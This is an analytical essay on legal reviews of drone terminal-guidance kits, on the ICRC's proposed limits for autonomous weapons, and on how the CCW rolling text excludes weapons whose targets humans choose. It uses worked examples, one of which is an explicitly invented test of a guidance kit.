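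US Army Regulation 27-53, *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019), covers off-the-shelf purchases and rapid fielding, so an urgent order for commercial guidance kits still needs review. *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by Army lawyers McKee and Colclough, describes the procedure. A central office, the National Security Law Division, reviews each weapon before fielding. Its lawyers ask whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. If it passes, they study how the Army plans to use it and assess any restrictions. They may also recommend training or rules of engagement.

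According to the UK government (2016), serving military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre carry out Britain's weapons reviews on behalf of the ministry's legal department. Britain reviews equipment bought from abroad even when the seller's armed forces have already reviewed it and use it. British forces that wanted a Ukrainian guidance kit would therefore need their own review, however well the kit had performed in combat.

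Lawyers write the opinion in all three systems, so its quality depends heavily on the evidence that engineers give them. A lawyer could answer the US Army's three questions about a tracker largely from a description of the design and its intended use. Australia's additional analysis requires performance data and tests in realistic scenarios, which are much more likely to reveal that a tracker switches from one vehicle to another.

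### How many states review weapons

Fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews in 2019, according to an article that Buchan cites. That count presumably includes the United States and Israel, which are not parties to the Protocol, so at most about one party in ten was known to comply. Few countries explain how they conduct their reviews. A compendium by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2017) covers nine: the United States, New Zealand and seven European states, including Britain, Germany and Belgium.

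Meetings on the subject have also been small. Fourteen states took part in a British forum in 2015, and eight sent experts to a meeting in Sydney in April 2024. In their report on the Sydney meeting, *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Wolf, Sanders and colleagues (2024) call the practice of legal review "far from universal". Governments presented their procedures again in Geneva in March 2025, at a meeting summarised in *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

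The number of reviewing states may be higher, because states tend to conduct reviews in secret and often classify the results. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether reviews work. Article 36 (2016), the British organisation named after the rule, found a lack of evidence that reviews had kept problematic weapons out of service. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't prove that reviews fail, since a weapon that lawyers rejected in secret would leave little public trace. States could answer the criticism by publishing their test methods, which would reveal less than publishing the results.

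Ukraine's practice is unclear, including whether the state approval behind a drone's catalogue code involves a legal review. Ukraine is not in SIPRI's compendium and did not attend the Sydney meeting, but the same is true of most states, so its absence does not show that it does no reviews. Its published guidelines on unmanned systems cover how crews should conduct an attack, which is a separate matter from whether anyone tested the tracker beforehand.

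### Added kits and changing software

Buchan argues that sensors and software are part of a weapon system when they are critical to an attack. A guidance module that meets this test would need review, even though it contains no explosive and a supplier might argue that it is not a weapon. The Netherlands and Switzerland take the same view of a targeting sensor built into a missile. According to an ICRC blog post, Belgium reviews weapons in its arsenal again when a modification, such as an added accessory, alters their function. Of these examples, the Belgian practice is the closest to the case of a guidance kit fitted to a drone already in service.

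The buyer cannot rely solely on the manufacturer's hit rates or another state's legal opinion, but the manufacturer may have the only large set of test results. Goussac and Liivoja warn in *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) that contracts and proprietary claims can prevent companies from sharing such data with reviewers. A state can avoid much of this problem by making access to the data a condition of purchase.

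An approved weapon may need a new review when its software is updated, depending on whose wording applies. McKee and Colclough describe a scenario in which an enemy hangs tyres on its tanks and the attackers' software stops recognising the tanks. The attackers may need to retrain the software within hours. The ICRC's position paper on autonomous weapons requires a new review for any modification that alters a weapon's function or effects, including software changes that affect how an autonomous weapon selects or engages targets.

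The last two columns of this table apply each wording to a machine-vision drone. They are inferences, not published rulings.

| Whose rule | What triggers a new review | Adding a guidance kit | Retraining the tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | A material modification | Yes | Only if the change is material |
| US Army | A field modification that substantially changes intended use or expected effects | Yes | Unsettled |
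| Britain | Any change in use or capability | Yes | Probably |
| Belgium | A modification that alters the weapon's function | Yes | Probably not, if it does the same job |
| ICRC | A modification that alters function or affects effects | Yes | Yes, if it changes what the drone hits |

Buchan argues that a state has to repeat the review only after a material change, and need not review AI continuously throughout its service life. By his test, making a drone smaller to save fuel needs no new review, but changing what it can attack does. Retraining is harder to classify, because the tracker's function stays the same but it may become better at tracking one kind of vehicle and worse at tracking another.

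McKee and Colclough think the US Army's central office could not keep up with changes at the pace seen in Ukraine. One option they suggest is for the office to approve a base system and let lawyers in the theatre of war review modifications. Buchan is concerned that, in battlefield reviews, commanders and their legal advisers may lack the technical knowledge to assess AI, or access to people who have it.

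A fixed set of tests could meet part of that concern. The central office would approve the base system together with the tests, and engineers would rerun the tests after every update. A lawyer near the front could then see from the results that the updated system picks the wrong vehicle twice as often, without having to understand a neural network. The central office would still review any new type of target. The tests would also have to cover the side effects of each update. For example, software that has learned to accept tanks covered in tyres as targets may also accept a farm trailer covered in tyres, so the tests should include one.

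Article 36 still applies in wartime, and an untested update can be as deadly as an untested weapon. But a six-month review is little use for software that changes every three weeks. Goussac and Liivoja compare buying military AI to buying a service rather than goods, because the supplier keeps changing the system. They want states to plan where reviews fit into accelerated procurement before pressure to field a system builds up.

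### Copeland's functional review

Copeland proposes an additional step, a functional review, that would test the software directly. He later developed the idea in a book, *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Reviewers would identify each task the software performs that targeting rules govern, and decide what standard of performance those rules require. They would then collect data on how the software performs the task in the places where troops will use it. They would also decide how much human control the weapon needs and who is responsible for it.

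Testers have to run the software through hypothetical scenarios that vary in terrain, weather and tactical situation. Copeland expects that a weapon may perform a task lawfully in one scenario but not in another. For a machine-vision kit, the main task is staying on the vehicle that the pilot marked, so testers need to measure how often the tracker switches to another vehicle.

Copeland also wants the review to continue throughout the weapon's life. Lawyers would tell designers the legal requirements at the start, decide whether the weapon is lawful before it enters service, and monitor it in use. When he wrote in March 2024, Australia planned to try out the functional step over the next 12 to 24 months.

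He designed the step for autonomous weapons. The American definition of these excludes a tracker that follows a pilot's mark, and the ICRC's paper excludes weapons whose autonomy is limited to locking on to pre-defined targets. But the method still works for such systems, because it starts from what the software does. Goussac and Liivoja likewise argue for reviewing any military AI function that international law regulates, without first settling whether the system counts as a new weapon. This is the better approach for guidance kits, because a drone that switches to a neighbour's truck does the same harm however it is classified.

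The hardest part of a review is deciding how much error to accept. Article 36 sets no acceptable error rate, and demanding perfection would rule out every weapon. According to Digital Watch's report *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies*, a speaker named Hagström said at a 2018 panel in Geneva that autonomous weapons cannot be perfectly predictable, so reviews depend on extensive testing and competent operators. Reviewers could compare a guidance kit with the weapons that troops would otherwise use. They could also consider how much harm errors cause as well as how often they occur, since a 2% error rate is much less serious among parked tanks than on a road full of buses.

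The ICRC wants a reviewer to be able to understand, predict and explain how an autonomous weapon works. Reviewers have reason to look beyond test scores because, as Buchan points out, a neural network may have a good record for reasons nobody understands and then fail in unfamiliar surroundings. The ICRC thinks a rigorous review should already lead states to impose many of the limits it recommends for autonomous weapons. But it also wants states to agree on common limits, because it considers reviews insufficient while states disagree about what existing law requires and two careful reviewers could reach different results on the same weapon.

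### An illustrative test of a guidance kit

The following example, including its results, is invented. A company offers a machine-vision kit for a drone that an army already uses. A pilot marks a vehicle, and the kit steers the drone for the last 400 m, which takes 16 seconds at 25 m/s.

Testers fly the drone without explosives and make it pull up just before it reaches the vehicle. They make 300 runs in each of five conditions, varying the vehicle, the light, the background and the angle of approach. A run counts as a failure if the tracker ends on anything other than the marked vehicle. If the tracker loses the vehicle and breaks off, the army has wasted a drone, but the run doesn't count as a failure for this purpose.

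| Condition | What the testers do | Failures in 300 runs | Failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | Park one truck in a field | 0 | Below 1% |
| Similar vehicles | Drive a truck of the same model past the marked one | 6 | Below 3.9% |
| Smoke | Hide the marked truck for two seconds, with a similar one nearby | 24 | Below 11% |
| Person entering the frame | Move a dummy up to the truck | 0 | Below 1% |
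| Loss of link | Cut the radio link at handover | 0 | Below 1% |

Zero failures do not mean that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 runs, p is about 1%. A kit that failed more often than that would have less than a 5% chance of getting through all 300 runs without a failure. For the rows with failures, the limits come from the same kind of calculation, using the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer.

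The result for the dummy shows only that someone walking into the picture seldom draws the tracker off the truck. That person would still be in danger, because a drone that stays on the truck would kill anyone standing next to it. To find out whether a pilot could save them, testers need separate runs with a working link, in which they time how quickly pilots notice the dummy and turn the drone away.

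The lost-link result also shows only that the kit keeps following the truck when the radio fails, as its designers intended. Whether it should do so near civilians is a legal question that testing cannot settle.

The rule of three also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the testers set up ten scenes and fly each one 30 times. If the tracker behaves the same way each time a scene is repeated, they have in effect made ten trials, not 300. Ten trials without a failure only put the failure rate below about 26%. Three hundred runs in summer also show little about how the tracker performs in snow, and even less about how it performs against an enemy who paints vehicles to confuse it.

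More runs narrow the estimate slowly. To show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, testers need 3,000 runs without a failure, and they have to start again after any update that might affect the result. Replaying recorded video to the software saves time but misses some errors, because in a real flight the tracker steers the camera, so a small mistake changes the next picture and can grow. A sensible programme would replay thousands of recordings after each update, then fly fewer runs in the conditions where the tracker did worst.

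### From test results to limits on use

The five results cannot be combined into a single failure rate for the kit, because the rate depends on where troops use it. If w is the share of attacks that take place in each condition and f the failure rate in that condition, the overall rate is

F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

In the tests, the tracker failed in none of the runs with a clear view, 2% of those with similar vehicles and 8% of those with smoke. If 90% of attacks in farmland have a clear view, 8% involve similar vehicles and 2% involve smoke, the drone would hit the wrong object in about 0.3% of attacks there. On a busy supply road where those shares are 40%, 40% and 20%, the rate would be 2.4%, more than seven times as high.

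A reviewer could approve the kit because of the farmland figure, reject it because of the road, or approve it with limits. Approving it with limits makes the best use of the tests. Buchan gives a similar example of a robotic vehicle armed with a machine gun. The vehicle distinguishes well between soldiers and civilians at low speed in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. A reviewer can pass such findings on to commanders as conditions of use.

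For the kit, the conditions might read as follows:

- **Target type:** vehicles of the sizes tested, and no attacks on people.
- **Place:** no handover if a similar vehicle is within 30 m of the target, or if smoke is likely to hide it.
- **Range:** handover at no more than 400 m, or 200 m where people are about.

The shorter range would halve the time the drone flies alone, to eight seconds, though it would not make the tracker more accurate in these tests. With a warhead that is dangerous out to 10 m, the area the pilot must confirm is clear of pedestrians would shrink from about 3,300 square metres to 1,400. But portable jammers can cut the link at 200 to 300 m, so the army would lose some drones before the pilot was allowed to hand over. A reviewer might accept those lost drones in a village but consider them unnecessary on an empty plain.

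A timer can enforce the 400 m limit by ending the attack if the drone flies alone for more than 16 seconds, and it is more dependable than an instruction to a tired pilot. The limits that depend on what is near the truck remain instructions, so reviewers should check that a pilot can follow them.

The rule on similar vehicles might fail that check. With the camera assumed earlier for drones in Ukraine, a 5 m truck seen from 400 m is 15 pixels long, so the pilot may be unable to tell whether the vehicle parked across the yard is the same model. A stricter rule, allowing no other vehicle in the picture, would be easier to apply. But the picture is about 214 m wide at that distance, so a car just outside it, travelling at 50 km/h, could reach the truck in about eight seconds, when the drone still has half its flight to go.

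## The Red Cross position: judging the attack before launch

The limits that one army's reviewers attach to a guidance kit bind only that army. The ICRC wants common limits set by treaty, and has called for a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2021. It cannot make law, but the Geneva Conventions grew out of its work, and governments pay attention to how it interprets them. It published its legal reasoning in a position paper in October 2025 and later reissued the paper with small updates. The paper sets a demanding standard for anyone who launches a weapon that finds its own targets. But most of the rules it proposes would not apply to a drone that follows a truck a pilot has marked.

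### What the definition leaves out

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates it, the weapon strikes if its sensors detect heat, shape, movement or a radio signal that fits a generalised target profile. The definition does not require AI, and it covers mines, some loitering munitions and the automatic guns that defend ships.

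The ICRC's definition and analysis do not cover weapons that are autonomous only in other functions, "for instance in navigation or in 'locking on' to pre-defined targets". The definition therefore excludes a Ukrainian drone with a tracker, a fire-and-forget anti-tank missile, and a SPICE-250 sent against one particular vehicle.

The exclusion is based on what the user knows. People who activate an autonomous weapon do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will set off a strike. They also cannot say exactly when or where it will happen. The ICRC argues that this creates legal difficulties that "do not exist, or do not exist to the same degree" when the user chooses a specific target, time and place.

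A pilot who marks a parked pickup from 500 m away has chosen all three fairly precisely. The choice becomes less precise as the flight gets longer. A glide bomb that takes eight minutes to reach a moving lorry fits the wording of the exclusion, which mentions only a pre-defined target, but does not fully fit the reason for it. The phrase "to the same degree" also implies that the difference is gradual, although the definition sets a sharp boundary.

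"Pre-defined" has to mean a particular object or group. If it meant a type of target, the radars Harpy attacks would be pre-defined too, because the crew loads their signals before launch, and the definition would cover hardly any weapons. On this reading, a drone whose software may attack another truck after losing the marked one does more than lock on, and the ICRC's limits should apply to it. They would probably not apply to a drone whose tracker switches to the wrong truck by mistake.

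### Duties that remain when a person picks the target

The proposed treaty limits would not cover weapons outside the definition, but existing law still does. The rules on distinction (attacking only military objectives and combatants), proportionality and precautions apply to every attack, and several of the ICRC's comments on these rules are relevant to terminal guidance.

The ICRC uses guided munitions as an example of a weapon that is not autonomous. Their users have to understand how the guidance works, because otherwise they cannot judge whether an attack is lawful when the enemy is falsifying satellite signals or laying smoke. A drone pilot has to understand a tracker for the same reason.

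Information about the target must also be current. The ICRC expects attackers to collect and analyse it up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. It does not consider advance instructions a sufficient precaution on their own. A crew with a working link therefore has to keep watching the target after lock-on.

The ICRC also argues that an attacker cannot excuse a missing precaution by citing the weapon's limits if another available weapon would have made the precaution feasible. It makes this argument about autonomous weapons that strike too fast for anyone to intervene, but the duty to choose weapons with care covers all weapons. A pilot who could just as well have used a fibre-optic drone near civilians therefore cannot excuse a missing precaution by saying that the screen went blank.

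### When the attack begins

The law leaves open when an attack starts if the weapon selects its own targets. The ICRC chooses the earliest of the starting points it considers, which is when a human activates the weapon. It counts each selection and engagement of a specific person or object as a separate attack, and it treats each of these attacks as having started at activation.

This means, oddly, that in the earlier example of Harpy and the radar truck, the attack on the truck began two hours before the truck was there. But the law already treats mines in a similar way. The ICRC points to the 1996 treaty rules on mines, under which several duties that normally apply to attacks begin when someone lays the mine. The early start also prevents a gap in which a weapon is searching for targets while its crew can say it is not yet attacking anything.

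The ICRC's other argument for treating activation as the start of the attack is weaker. The ICRC reasons that because humans must make the legal assessments, and can make them only before activation, the attack should begin at activation. Anyone who doubts that humans must make every assessment will not accept this conclusion. Sari cites the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik, who traces much of the dispute over autonomous weapons to different ideas of what counts as an attack. Kwik thinks the law would essentially rule out such weapons on the narrowest view, which treats each firing as a separate attack.

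Because the attack starts this early, the paper's central demand is that commanders make sure, at activation, that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, whatever triggers them, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. They must allow for every relevant change before impact that they could reasonably foresee. Elsewhere, the ICRC requires users to predict a weapon's effects only "with a reasonable degree of certainty". But it treats some failures of foresight as unlawful in themselves. If a commander sends out a weapon to hit troop carriers, and could have expected civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it too, the attack is indiscriminate even if the weapon happens to hit a troop carrier.

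Proportionality requires the same foresight, because a commander has to weigh the expected civilian harm of each possible strike against its military value. The ICRC allows the commander to judge that value in light of a larger attack when the strikes are connected, for example when several loitering munitions attack radars as part of one air raid on an air-defence system. Unconnected strikes need separate assessments, and a commander cannot treat an open-ended campaign as "the whole attack".

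### How the limits make foresight possible

The ICRC wants a treaty to narrow what autonomous weapons can do after launch, because nobody could foresee every strike by a weapon that roams a city for a day. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. All others could attack only military objectives by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The treaty would also limit how long these weapons operate, the area they cover and the number of targets they engage, though the ICRC proposes no figures.

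The limit on target type follows from how quickly an object's status can change. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August for the talks in Geneva, gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to purely civilian use before the strike. If such trips can end at any moment, the chance that this one has ended by the time of impact is

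p = 1 − e^(−t/T)

where t is the time since a person last checked the bus and T is the average length of a trip. Suppose T is 30 minutes. A drone that hits the bus 20 seconds after the pilot's check has a 1% chance of hitting a civilian object. For a glide bomb with eight minutes to fly, the chance is 23%, and for a munition that has loitered for two hours it is 98%. For a tank, T is so long that p stays near zero in all three cases. A treaty can therefore keep p low by restricting targets to objects like tanks or by keeping t short, and the ICRC proposes to do both.

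The calculation supports excluding most locking-on weapons, because 1% is a much smaller problem than 98%. It gives less support to excluding the glide bomb.

Target profiles are also less reliable for objects that are not military by nature. The ICRC contrasts a weapon that detects the signature of an enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match, with one that detects the type of utility truck enemy soldiers have taken over, which fleeing civilians may also be driving.

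The ICRC says a person must, where feasible, be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and switch it off in time. Otherwise, the weapon needs a mechanism that destroys or disables it. The ICRC models its limits on older treaties. The 1996 rules on mines limit how long some mines can stay live, and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition seeks a single target object and can destroy itself. The ICRC also argues that its limits largely match present practice, since armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and under supervision.

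The table shows which rules would apply if states adopted the ICRC's proposals, comparing an attack on a target that a pilot has marked with an attack by a weapon that finds its own target.

| Issue | Drone following a marked target | Weapon that finds its own target |
|---|---|---|
| People as targets | Allowed if the person is a lawful target | Banned |
| Objects that are military only by use, location or purpose | Allowed while that lasts | Banned |
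| Civilians nearby | Proportionality and precautions apply | No use where civilians are present |
| Time and area | No fixed limit | Limited |
| Ability to stop the weapon | Only as far as existing precautions require it | Required where feasible, otherwise self-destruction or neutralisation |

A drone that found the pickup loaded with mortar rounds by matching a profile would break the treaty, because the truck is a military objective only through its use. If a pilot had marked the truck, the drone could attack it in a village street, subject to the ordinary rules.

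### The soldier who surrenders after the pilot's mark

The ICRC argues for banning autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a person's status "may change within seconds from being a lawful target to being protected", as when a soldier is wounded, loses consciousness or surrenders. The ICRC doubts that a weapon matching sensor readings to a profile could distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender from one about to shoulder it and fire.

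Suppose a Ukrainian or Russian pilot marks a soldier crossing a field and hands control to the software at 500 m. The soldier sees the drone, drops the rifle and raises both hands. Jamming has cut the video, so the pilot does not know, and the tracker keeps following the same outline. Twenty seconds after the mark, the drone hits someone who is no longer a lawful target. The ICRC warns that a person's status can change within seconds, as this soldier's did. The proposed ban would not cover the drone, even though its tracker is no better than a target profile at recognising surrender.

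The ICRC can give a partial answer. A weapon that hunts for people may pick out someone who is already lying wounded, because no human has looked first. A pilot who looks before marking can avoid this. The remaining risk is that the person's condition changes after the mark, but there are only 20 seconds for that to happen instead of hours. Some grounds for the ban also have little to do with speed. The ICRC is concerned that swarms of such weapons would keep striking soldiers who are already out of the fight and leave no survivors, and the law forbids fighting on that basis. In the August paper, the ICRC adds that police might use these weapons and that armed groups and criminals might obtain them. The concern about armed groups also applies to cheap trackers.

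Older weapons also support the Red Cross position. A howitzer shell can fly for a minute, three times as long as the 20 seconds in which nobody can stop this drone, and the law has never required gunners to rule out the possibility that someone in the target area will surrender before the shell lands. A treaty that covered every weapon nobody can stop for 20 seconds would cover much of the world's artillery, and many states would presumably refuse to join.

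This answer does not fully solve the problem. Soldiers seldom see a shell coming, but they often see or hear a small drone, and its approach may be what makes them surrender. If so, they are most likely to surrender in the seconds when nobody is watching, and a formula that treats changes as random, like the one for the bus, would understate the risk. Unlike gunners, who usually cannot see the soldier or turn the weapon away, the pilot could do both and gave up that ability at the handover.

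The ICRC's reason therefore applies to the marked soldier too, though less strongly than to a weapon that searches for people. But the ICRC's remedy for the marked soldier is different. It relies on existing law, under which a pilot who can foresee a surrender should keep control for as long as feasible or use a drone controlled through a cable. A treaty could go further without restricting artillery, for example by limiting how long a drone may home on a person with nobody able to stop it, but the ICRC has not proposed this. A five-second limit would be a real military disadvantage, because portable jammers can cut the link for the last 8 to 12 seconds of the flight.

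### Judgment in advance, or through a machine

Lawyers were arguing about the timing of legal judgment well before the position paper. In March 2016, the ICRC invited experts and representatives of 20 states to a meeting on the subject, recorded in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). Richard Moyes, of the organisation Article 36, contributed a paper on human control over individual attacks. He started from Article 57, which addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These are people, so in his view, as Sari quotes it, a machine may not identify and attack an objective unless a human applies legal judgment to an attack "on that specific military objective at that time". Programming that judgment into a machine, he argued, would be "an abrogation of human agency with respect to the law".

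Moyes's test may be stricter on terminal guidance than the ICRC's definition. A pilot who marks a pickup applies judgment to a specific objective, but whether this happens "at that time" depends on how many seconds pass before impact. Article 36 (2016) also listed "a potential for timely intervention" among the key elements of human control, which a fire-and-forget missile does not allow after launch. Article 36 added that its list did not settle how much control is enough.

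Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti go further, arguing that the law obliges attackers to exercise discretion, meaning a fresh judgment on the case at hand, and that automated systems cannot do this. By Sari's account, they accept that this makes autonomous weapons unlawful. Their argument applies less strongly to weapons that home on a target a person has chosen, because a person has exercised discretion about that target. It leaves open what happens when circumstances change after the choice.

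Other lawyers read the same article more permissively. Sari cites Marco Sassòli's view that the duties of planners and decision-makers apply before the attack, not at the moment of engagement. Sassòli agrees that all rules of IHL are addressed to humans, but does not think this prevents humans from exercising judgment in advance. Tim McFarland finds no explicit requirement that a human rather than software complete the steps of targeting. William Boothby notes that parts of Article 57 are in the passive voice and considers the article "agnostic" about whether a human or a machine takes the precautions.

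The article's wording does not settle this. Sari adds that the French text, unlike the English and Spanish, is not limited to natural persons, but the negotiators of 1977 probably did not choose the phrase with software in mind. A more useful question is what a judgment about the specific attack adds. Moyes's side can argue that general categories hide exceptions, such as the truck that has just changed hands, that only someone looking at the specific case will notice. But the people who followed the white Corolla in Kabul looked at a specific case for eight hours and were wrong throughout.

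The two camps disagree in principle but reach similar practical conclusions. Boothby thinks the law permits machines to take precautions, but he doubts that weapons making their own attack decisions could comply with it in the foreseeable future, except in unusual battle spaces without civilians. The ICRC would confine such weapons to much the same places.

### Sari's objection

Sari accepts that the ICRC's limits follow from its premises, but he thinks the premises contradict each other. The ICRC holds that humans must determine whether each attack is lawful before activating the weapon, and cannot delegate this to a machine. But on his reading, nobody can finish verifying a target until the weapon has found it. Nobody could then fulfil the duty as the ICRC requires, so every autonomous weapon would be unlawful. Yet the ICRC proposes to ban only two kinds and restrict the rest.

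Sari therefore sees two consistent positions. One can accept, with Lieblich and Benvenisti, that all such weapons are unlawful, or, as he prefers, give up the claim that people may never delegate a legal assessment. He also finds it hard to apply the ICRC's exception, which lets machines carry out "certain technical tasks", because software that matches a radar signal to a library at a set level of confidence also tests how reliable the information is, which is part of verification.

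In its position paper, the ICRC rejects sweeping or anticipatory classification of objects "except to some extent" for those that are military by nature. It could therefore reply that a commander may classify hostile radars in advance because their status is so stable, and that the limits on area and time make the prediction nearly as good as a look at the individual radar. Its rules on supervision also require people to keep checking that judgment after activation and to stop the weapon if something has changed.

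This makes the ICRC's position workable, but it does not fully answer Sari. If nobody looks at the radar, the weapon still confirms that it is a radar, so the ICRC has accepted some delegation under strict conditions. Its position would be more accurate if it acknowledged this and defended the conditions. Sari's alternative is also incomplete, because it relies on performance standards for the machine that nobody has written yet. Until they exist, limits on targets, time and place are easier to check than a claim that software is good enough.

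This dispute matters less for a weapon that homes on a marked target, because the pilot can verify the truck before the handover. Both sides also expect attackers to keep updating their information about the target after the first check.

The ICRC does not seem to have answered Sari in public. In its August paper, published at about the same time as his article, it called the current draft's description of autonomous weapons "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it. On 18 November, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC warned states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Six days later its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (*ICRC president*, 2026).

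Taken literally, these appeals cover more than the ICRC's definition does. No one controls the last seconds of a drone's flight when it follows a marked soldier through jamming, but the proposed limits would not apply to it. The ICRC told the UN Secretary-General in 2024 that the principle of human control should guide how states interpret a treaty, even if the text does not explicitly require it. That could help with borderline cases, such as software that may replace a lost target with a similar one, but it could hardly extend the treaty to a weapon that the treaty's own definition excludes.

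## The Geneva text that leaves out human-chosen targets

The ICRC's proposals exclude weapons that lock on to pre-defined targets, but only states can write such an exclusion into a treaty. States discuss autonomous weapons in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which works by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 parties can block a text. From 2024 to 2026 the group worked on a "rolling text", a draft of elements for a possible international instrument. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised the draft after each round of talks.

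Subparagraph 1A of that text determines whether a weapon that homes in on a target chosen by people counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. It became paragraph 25A in the group's final report.

### From "or" to "and"

The text divides an attack into three functions: identifying a target (recognising an object as something the weapon may attack), selecting it (choosing that object to attack) and engaging it (striking it). States disagreed for years about how many of these functions a weapon must perform alone to count as autonomous.

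In its 2019 conclusions, the group referred to autonomy in identifying, selecting or engaging a target. The first rolling text, of November 2024, was narrower, requiring a weapon to engage the target by itself and also to identify "and/or" select it. Suppose an officer picks out one lorry in a reconnaissance photograph and fires a missile whose seeker finds the lorry in flight. The officer has selected the target, and the seeker identifies and engages it. The missile could count as autonomous under the "and/or" wording, but not if a weapon must perform all three functions.

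The question was still open in September 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a revised section on 3 September, further suggestions on 4 September, and a chair's note on the critical functions on 5 September, the last day of the session. By December the text used the narrower version. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Norway later said that accepting this change was "a big concession".

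The "and" did not fully reassure states that use homing missiles. A seeker that finds three lorries on the road and homes on one has arguably selected it, whatever the officer intended. The December version of subparagraph 1A added to the doubt by keeping a weapon within the characterisation even if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". An officer who loads a picture of a lorry into a missile might be choosing that lorry, or might only be setting parameters.

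### The exclusion and its rewordings

At the next session, in March 2026, the chair circulated revised text on the night of Wednesday, 4 March, and delegations debated the part on characterisation the next morning, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. The revision added a second sentence to subparagraph 1A, which excludes a system when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack choose the target themselves.

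The sentence changed several times over the next six months. Most of the evidence comes from automatic transcripts of the meetings, which the UN publishes but does not treat as official records.

| Date in 2026 | What people must determine for the weapon to be excluded |
|---|---|
| March | "the specific target or targets" |
| 5 June | "the specific target or group of targets" |
| 11 August (chair's suggestion) | The specific target or *specific* group of targets |
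| 31 August (chair's revision) | The same, "and the moment of engagement" |
| 4 September | A specific target or specific group, with the chair's explanation on record |

The March version required people to have chosen each target. The June version mattered most because it introduced the term "group of targets", which could mean anything from four tanks in a field to every tank in a province.

The final report kept the exclusion. On 4 September, the chair put the paragraph on the screen and read out how states had agreed to understand it. According to the UN transcript, he said that a specific group is one that the people behind the attack "have themselves determined", for example a particular formation. If people name only a category and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the exclusion does not apply. The group adopted the report by consensus that evening.

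The words "and the moment of engagement" are less certain to have survived. The chair added them on the Monday, and on the Thursday he was still holding the paragraph back for more work. His explanation on the Friday covered groups but not timing.

### Three attacks under the wording

A pilot who marks one tank and hands the drone to its tracker has determined a specific target, so the text excludes the drone. The sentence was written for this case, and every version since March would exclude the drone. It would still be excluded if the tracker slid onto a neighbouring vehicle, because the test is which target people determined, not what the weapon hits.

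The result is harder to defend if the weapon waits. Suppose a crew sends a loitering munition to destroy one particular tank when it comes out of a barn. A munition such as Harop, which can stay in the air for nine hours, might strike nine hours after the crew's decision, compared with 20 seconds for a drone that flies alone only at the end of its flight. Without the words on timing, the text excludes both weapons. Adding those words would probably bring the munition under the text, but the drone would stay excluded because its pilot fixes the moment of impact to within a few seconds.

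In the second attack, a commander watches six armoured troop carriers drive into a village and disperse among the houses, then sends six munitions after them. Three armoured ambulances built on the same chassis are already parked there. If the software cannot tell the nine vehicles apart and picks six at random, an average of two munitions will hit ambulances (6 × 3/9 = 2).

Under the chair's explanation, this attack seems to be excluded because the commander identified a particular formation. If the commander had instead ordered strikes on any carriers of that type in the village, the same munitions with the same software would be covered. The distinction matters because in the first case somebody has at least seen the six vehicles and judged them to be lawful targets. But it does not protect the ambulances, because the exclusion depends on whether people determined the group and does not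 require that the weapon can find that group again.

In the third attack, software scans a drone's video and draws a box around anything it classifies as a military vehicle. An operator taps to accept each box without looking closely. Formally, a person has determined every target. The tap is also human intervention, so the weapon may fall outside the characterisation even without the exclusion.

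Suppose the software proposes 100 targets and ten are wrong. An operator who catches eight of the errors lets two strikes on wrong targets go ahead. One who accepts everything lets all ten go ahead, as would happen with no operator. The word "determine" could support a stricter reading. Israel told the group that a weapon is not a lethal autonomous weapon system when a human "exercises judgment and selects the target", a standard that tapping on boxes hardly meets. But the chair's explanation leaves open how much checking it takes to determine a target, so a state that wanted its weapon excluded could argue that a tap is enough.

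The rolling text calls on states to counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it, but only for lethal autonomous weapon systems. If the operator's tap on a target is enough to exclude a weapon from that category, the provision does not cover the operator who most needs it.

### The case for leaving these weapons out

Supporters of the exclusion want to keep the text from covering weapons that armed forces already use lawfully. China told the group that emerging technologies should not include long-standing weapons that international law already regulates. It worried that the sentence on parameters could bring missiles under the text, and asked the chair to delete that sentence. France, which supported the whole paragraph, said that if a human does the targeting, the weapon falls outside this text but remains subject to international humanitarian law.

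Another, more principled argument is that the talks are about machines choosing what to attack. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) calls the capacity to select a target without human intervention the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon. If a person has chosen the tank, the central concern does not arise, and a text that still covered the missile would regulate guidance in general. This is close to the American argument about lock-on after launch.

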